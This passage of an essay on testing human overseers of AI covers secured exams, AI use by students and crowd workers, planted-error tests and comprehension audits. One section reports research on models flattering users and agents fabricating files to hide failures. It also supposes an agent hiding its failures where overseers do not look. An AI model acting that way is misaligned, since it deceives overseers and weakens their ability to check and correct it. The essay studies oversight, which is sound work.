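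Station-based exams take a lot of staff time. Ten stations of eight minutes use 80 minutes of examiners' time per student, or about $33 at the same hourly rate, before the university pays for actors, rooms and equipment. A fair exam also accounts for the physical demands of each task. A student with a hand tremor may interpret a scan well but struggle at a station that requires fine needlework, and whether that should count against her depends on the job.

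### Assessment across a whole degree

A university can trust its degrees without securing every assignment. Under programme-level assessment, which medical schools have done much to develop, staff decide what a graduate must be able to do, then choose a few points at which students have to show it under secure conditions. Most other work is for practice and feedback. A panel reviews several years of evidence together before deciding whether a student progresses.

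Combining results makes the decision more reliable. If two equivalent orals, with different examiners, would correlate at *r*, then the average of *k* such orals has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

A single oral with a reliability (*r*) of 0.5 is a poor basis for denying someone a degree. The average of four orals has a reliability of 0.8, and the average of eight about 0.89. These figures hold only if all the orals measure the same ability. Averaging a brilliant result in anatomy with a failure in pharmacology would give a stable score but obscure a dangerous gap, so candidates still need to pass each essential subject separately.

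The approach also makes orals practical to staff. In the staffing example, one oral a year with two examiners needs six people instead of 48. However, each secured assessment then matters more to the student, and a skill taught only in an unsecured course may go unchecked. Programmes can also collect evidence from ordinary teaching. Wright and Ji describe a master's programme at the University of Manchester where students' responses to supervision count towards their assessment, and supervision logs record about five hours of conversation per student. A supervisor who has talked with a student for five hours will probably know whether the student understands the dissertation. But supervision takes a lot of staff time, and a supervisor who likes a student may mark the work generously.

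The University of Sydney has turned the same idea into a rule with its "two-lane" approach. In the secured lane, students show what they can do under supervision, using AI only if the task calls for it. In the open lane, they may use AI, and teachers are expected to help them use it well. The university stopped banning AI in unsupervised work because it couldn't enforce the ban. Open assignments can still teach students a great deal, but the marks show only what students can do with assistance.

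The University of Bath uses a similar model. The Office for Students credits it with making Bath's assessments more resilient to AI, but this is a judgement about their design, not a measure of what students know. The cost and fairness of a two-lane system depend on which exams, orals or practical tests a department puts in the secured lane. Its security depends on the rule for combining marks from the two lanes, because a student who fails the secured test could still pass overall with a high open mark unless she has to pass both.

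### The English regulator and its critics

In November 2026, the Office for Students and Advance HE, a charity that supports teaching in higher education, published research based on conversations with over 300 students and staff between June and September. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI in education*, reports that 91 of them were students or their representatives. The research found that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without having the knowledge being tested. It also found that students are often unsure what the rules allow, and that universities usually can't prove whether someone followed them.

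Participants described classmates who finished an assessment in minutes and got marks similar to those of students who had done the work. These accounts explain why an honest student might feel foolish. The researchers held discussions and interviews rather than surveying a random sample, so they can't tell how common the practice is.

The regulator now expects universities to design assessments that confirm what students know and can do, and assumes in its guidance that secure assessment will often be the most effective way to do this. It also wants students to learn to use AI well. Josh Fleming, its director of strategy, called for "far greater use of AI-free assessment", according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026). A university that fails to meet the regulator's requirements could face new conditions on its registration, a fine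 or the suspension of public funding. Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* describes another report that goes further and calls for an end to unsupervised exams.

Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, replied that a push back to in-person assessment would be the "worst thing" universities could do, because such exams test students' skills poorly (Times Higher Education, *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’*, 2026). Her objection has some merit. Few graduates will ever write for two hours by hand without looking anything up, and an exam can't easily test whether someone can plan a six-month research project. Ipeirotis and Rizakos turned to orals partly because a timed, closed-book exam left no room for open-ended questions about students' own projects.

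But the objection applies more to one kind of exam than to secure assessment in general. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, points out that the regulator's report uses the word "traditional" only once and also supports realistic tasks that include AI. Presentations, performances and practical tests can be secure too. For future overseers in particular, a university needs to test some work done without AI, even if they will have AI in their jobs.

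Universities UK, which represents the institutions, replied that many have already changed how they assess students and that different subjects need different methods, according to 凤凰网's *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. McVitty accepts that universities are responsible for their standards but thinks they need practical help making changes more than another statement of what to change, especially when they have little money for it.

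### Whether secured tests make students practise

Secure exams filter students without teaching them, so they increase the supply of people who can oversee AI mainly if expecting an exam leads students to do more of their own coursework. The Office for Students argues that insecure assessment weakens the incentive to learn, which suggests that securing it would restore some of that incentive.

How much an exam restores the incentive for students to do their own coursework depends on how much the exam counts toward the final mark. Suppose a student gets 60 for coursework and 65 on the exam if she does the coursework herself, but 68 and 45 if she outsources it.

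| Weight of the secured exam | Final mark, own coursework | Final mark, outsourced coursework |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| 40% | 62.0 | 58.8 |
| 100% | 65.0 | 45.0 |

In this invented example, outsourcing raises the student's final mark if the exam counts for less than about 29% of it. If the exam counts for 40%, outsourcing lowers her mark by about three points, and she may accept that loss in exchange for 30 free hours. The loss can deter her only if she foresees it, and the Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot did not foresee theirs.

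The evidence from schools is discouraging. Many of the Chinese pupils seem to have outsourced their homework despite monthly closed-book exams. Copying fell at MIT, but the physics department had changed its teaching and software as well as its grading. Based on research with students, Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) concludes that the gap between submitting work and understanding it is older than AI and that the design of assessments is widening it.

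If only the secured exam counts, students have no reason to outsource coursework, but they may not do it at all. Some will skip a term of problem sets and cram in the last two weeks. Frequent short tests could prevent some of this, as could oral exams in which students explain the problem set they handed in that week. Both reward practice soon after it happens, but they need staff time.

A university could test this directly by randomly assigning its classes to different exam weights, or to weekly orals instead of a single final exam. Researchers would record how long students spent on coursework and test them all without AI a year later. If students in the classes with more secure assessment got the same results as the others, employers could still use secured assessment as a filter, but universities would need another way to get students to practise.

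## Testing overseers directly

Even a degree based on secure exams is only indirect evidence that someone can judge an AI's work. An employer could instead test how well overseers judge that work. This might also reveal overseers who know the subject but have an AI do the checking, which no degree can rule out.

### When the people who judge AI use AI

AI developers have long bought human judgments from crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated how many of these workers were using a chatbot to do the work. Around June 2023, they paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. Ordinary detectors did badly on such short texts, so the researchers trained their own on human summaries from an earlier study and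 on summaries by ChatGPT. Their detector classified 15 to 21 of the 46 summaries (33% to 46%) as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold they set.

The researchers had also recorded keystrokes, which showed that workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything. The detector classified all five as human. But the sample was small, and chatbots are good at summarising. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at about 30%. The share fell by roughly half when researchers asked workers not to use AI and made copying and pasting harder.

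A more recent paper, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), surveyed researchers who hire such workers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers this way, 44 had seen AI-written ones. That is a share of researchers, not of workers. Some researchers had probably missed AI-written answers, since 60% of those with more than five years' experience had seen them. Six of the 44 had left the AI-written answers in their data without marking them. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

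Developers now also buy training data from professionals. Software can test whether a program runs but not whether a financial analysis is good, so AI companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work, as 凤凰网 explains. Mercor, which supplies these contractors, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. It pays them more than $2 million a day in total, according to Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*. People doing this work include recent graduates with advanced degrees who face a poor job market, bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports. A student who outsourced her coursework could therefore be training AI systems soon after graduating, without the years of work that might have taught her what she missed.

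These firms do vet people. One Mercor contractor described an interview with an AI that asked about her CV, then a background check and monitoring software on her computer. In *I Work in Hollywood*, another contractor describes spending 20 unpaid hours on tests before getting a first contract, and having to give an opinion of a mediocre AI-written story. Outsource Accelerator reports that time-tracking software is meant to stop contractors from using AI to critique AI.

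A remote skills test has the same weaknesses as a remote exam. For example, the software can't see a phone lying next to the computer. The person who passed the vetting also may not be the one doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training jobs, which pay far more than the same jobs in poorer countries. Someone who works through a bought account may be competent, but the account holder's vetting isn't evidence of that.

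Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how often expert contractors secretly use AI. The 2023 figures are a poor guide because those workers earned a fixed sum per summary and could earn more per hour by working faster. The contractors above were paid by the hour, so they had less reason to rush, though they may still have wanted to avoid effort.

### How weak judgments reach later systems

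Unreliable ratings do lasting damage if developers train models on them. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired overseers approve work hastily, and training on those approvals leads an agent to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers check these even less carefully, so their approvals become even less reliable. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever they measure approval but want correct work. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those parts of its work.

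An overseer who never learned the subject would contribute to the loop in the same way. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one that is better written. Raters who know the subject always choose the correct answer, while the others judge by the writing and choose the correct answer only 20% of the time. If half of the raters know the subject, the correct answer wins 60% of the comparisons, and training favours it. If only 30% know the subject, the correct answer wins 44%, and training favours the wrong one.

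In this invented example, the switch comes when the share of knowledgeable raters falls below 37.5%. A small loss of expertise could therefore do great harm near that point but very little far above it. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the uninformed raters mostly make the same mistake. If they guessed at random, the correct answer would still be chosen 65% of the time, even with only 30% of raters knowing the subject.

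The loop is still a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them, and research in which agents fabricated files to conceal failures. They cite no study that followed overseers and a system through repeated rounds of training. Developers can avoid the loop where automated tests show whether the work is right, as they can for some code. Where tests can't do this, Mitchell and colleagues want developers to check approvals against an independent measure of how well people oversee the system.

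### Planted errors

One way to get such a measure is to slip a known error into an AI's output and see whether the overseer catches it. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries, and suggest that an employer give overseers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining.

*EduPanel* tested 12 people this way, all with a degree and some teaching experience. They rated 12 teaching videos in science, mathematics and computing on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which gave 26 usable planted errors. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the tampering.

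The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted false scores and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point ones. If 50 of 1,000 AI outputs were wrong, overseers with the experts' overall rates would catch 22 of them and object to 95 correct ones.

The experts rated each video before seeing the AI's score. They then changed only 21% of their ratings where that score was a planted error, hardly more than the 17% they changed where it was correct. *EduPanel* concludes that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. This is less worrying than it sounds, because an expert whose first rating was right had no reason to change it.

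The study provides little evidence on whether overseers need domain expertise, because the researchers excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video. A more revealing error, which nobody planted, came from the narrator of a biology video, who placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI judge flagged it, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one had commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. To test whether domain expertise matters, researchers would have to plant errors like this one and give the same test to specialists and non-specialists.

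Planted errors are also an imprecise way to judge one person. An overseer who catches 11 of 26 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 25% to 61%. A more precise estimate requires more planted errors, and in real use the employer must remove each one before anyone acts on it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to rate performance. Staff might then learn to spot the kinds of errors the employer plants without getting better at spotting real ones.

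A missed error doesn't show why the overseer missed it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) draws on a theory that an effective overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be motivated to do the job properly, and be in control of her own actions, which she may not be if she is exhausted. In the paper's workshops, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. An expert who misses an error in those conditions may still know the subject very well.

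### Comprehension audits

Planted errors work best when overseers judge many similar items, such as scans or exam answers. They are harder to use on a research project that takes months and has no single right answer. For AI research, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes at least three-quarters of their new code, so staff can easily approve work they don't understand.

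The auditors would examine whoever directed a piece of work and accepted its results, however much of it an AI did. They would give short notice, to make cramming difficult, and might question the team for up to 90 minutes. The team would have to explain how the work was designed, how the software behaves, why they made the main decisions and what the results show. The team could use AI to find and display material but not to answer. They wouldn't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already understands.

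If the team failed, the company would have to pause every release that depends on the work until the team closed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit would temporarily lose permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Individuals would face no disciplinary action, which Bodkin and colleagues hope will reduce the temptation to cheat.

A company can't audit everything, so the auditors would take a sample. If a share *f* of all projects would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

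1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, the first case takes 35 audits instead of 17.

A team would pass if, for each important question, at least one member could answer it. That is reasonable for joint research, but a team of ten could keep passing while only one member understood the work. The proposal deals with this only when that person leaves, and gives her colleagues about two months to learn an important system before they may continue changing it. The audits could miss a decline in the number of experts until very few were left.

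Bodkin and colleagues have not yet piloted the audits and say the grading criteria need practical testing. They did look for signs that people were paying less attention to code in public AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line of AI-assisted code as they had per line of code in early 2024. The rate for code with no detected AI use had also fallen, to 46% of the early 2024 level. Reviewers may have had too much to read, or the code may have needed fewer comments, and comment rates don't measure whether anyone understood the code.

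### Delayed tests without AI

Trattner proposes a way to measure what people can still do after practising with AI. His protocol concerns people who check whether claims are true, such as a health claim circulating online. It uses two quantities. The *tool-removal cost* measures how much the AI helps someone who has it now:

tool-removal cost = accuracy now with AI − accuracy now without AI.

The *epistemic transfer effect* measures how earlier practice with AI affects people's later work without it:

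epistemic transfer effect = later accuracy after practice with AI − later accuracy after some other activity.

To measure the second quantity, researchers give everyone the same kind of test a week or two later, without AI and on new claims, because people might remember the answers to old ones. The choice of comparison matters too. Suppose researchers randomly assign trainee fact-checkers to three groups, with these invented results.

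| Practice | Accuracy now, with AI | Accuracy now, without AI | Accuracy later, new claims, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 88% | 65% | 62% |
| Without AI | not tested | not tested | 70% |
| None | not tested | not tested | 58% |

The tool-removal cost is 88 − 65, or 23 points. The epistemic transfer effect is 62 − 70, or −8 points, compared with practising unaided, and 62 − 58, or +4 points, compared with not practising. Practice with AI taught the trainees something, but less than unaided practice did. The comparison with unaided practice is more relevant to outsourced coursework, because the student was supposed to do the work herself.

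A large tool-removal cost could mean that the tool is excellent, that people do badly without it, or both, so it doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill.

Trattner has tried only part of the protocol. In his study, 552 American adults practised judging ten health claims, and 474 returned about eight days later to judge 16 new ones without AI. During practice, some saw the AI's verdict at once, while others had to look at evidence and commit to an answer first. The data didn't clearly show whether either method led to better judgments later. In a test straight after practice, accuracy was 19 to 28 percentage points higher with AI than without it, but the trials with AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the gap. The AI's verdicts were also always correct, so the study couldn't test whether people would notice a mistake.

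### What a pass would certify

| Test | How far it has been tried | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | one small study (*EduPanel*) | this person catches errors of this kind in these conditions |
| Comprehension audit | only proposed | someone on the team understood this work when they approved it |
| Delayed test without AI | partly tried | this person can judge new cases unaided |
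| Secured academic exam | in wide use | this person knew the examined material that day |

The epistemic transfer effect compares group averages, so a university could use it to choose between two ways of teaching, but it can't certify an individual. An employer would look at an applicant's own score on the delayed test instead.

The test an employer needs depends on what the overseer has to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding kinds of effective oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it just enough that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. A test without AI is most relevant to taking over, while a test with planted errors measures detection directly. For the most demanding kind, an employer would also have to count how often the overseer rejects correct work and compare the joint results with the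 AI's own.

An academic exam is broader than a planted-error test. A medical student answers questions on hundreds of conditions, including rare ones, whereas a planted-error test covers only the mistakes someone thought to plant. The exam result is also useful to any employer, whichever AI system the graduate will oversee. A planted-error result may go out of date when the developer releases a new model that makes different mistakes.

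But an exam taken without AI can't show whether a person will stick to a correct judgment when an AI contradicts it. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, although they presumably knew enough to pass an exam. An employer could reasonably require both a secured exam in the subject and regular tests on the job with planted errors. A graduate who had outsourced her coursework but learned the subject later could pass both, which is fair, since the employer needs to know what she can do now.

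Experts still have to write the direct tests. Planting a believable error in the reading of a head scan takes a good radiologist, and marking the test requires knowing the right answer. A few experts could write tests for thousands of overseers, but only if the questions stayed secret. Auditors at KPMG and EY shared the answers to their training tests, so employers would need a steady supply of new tests.
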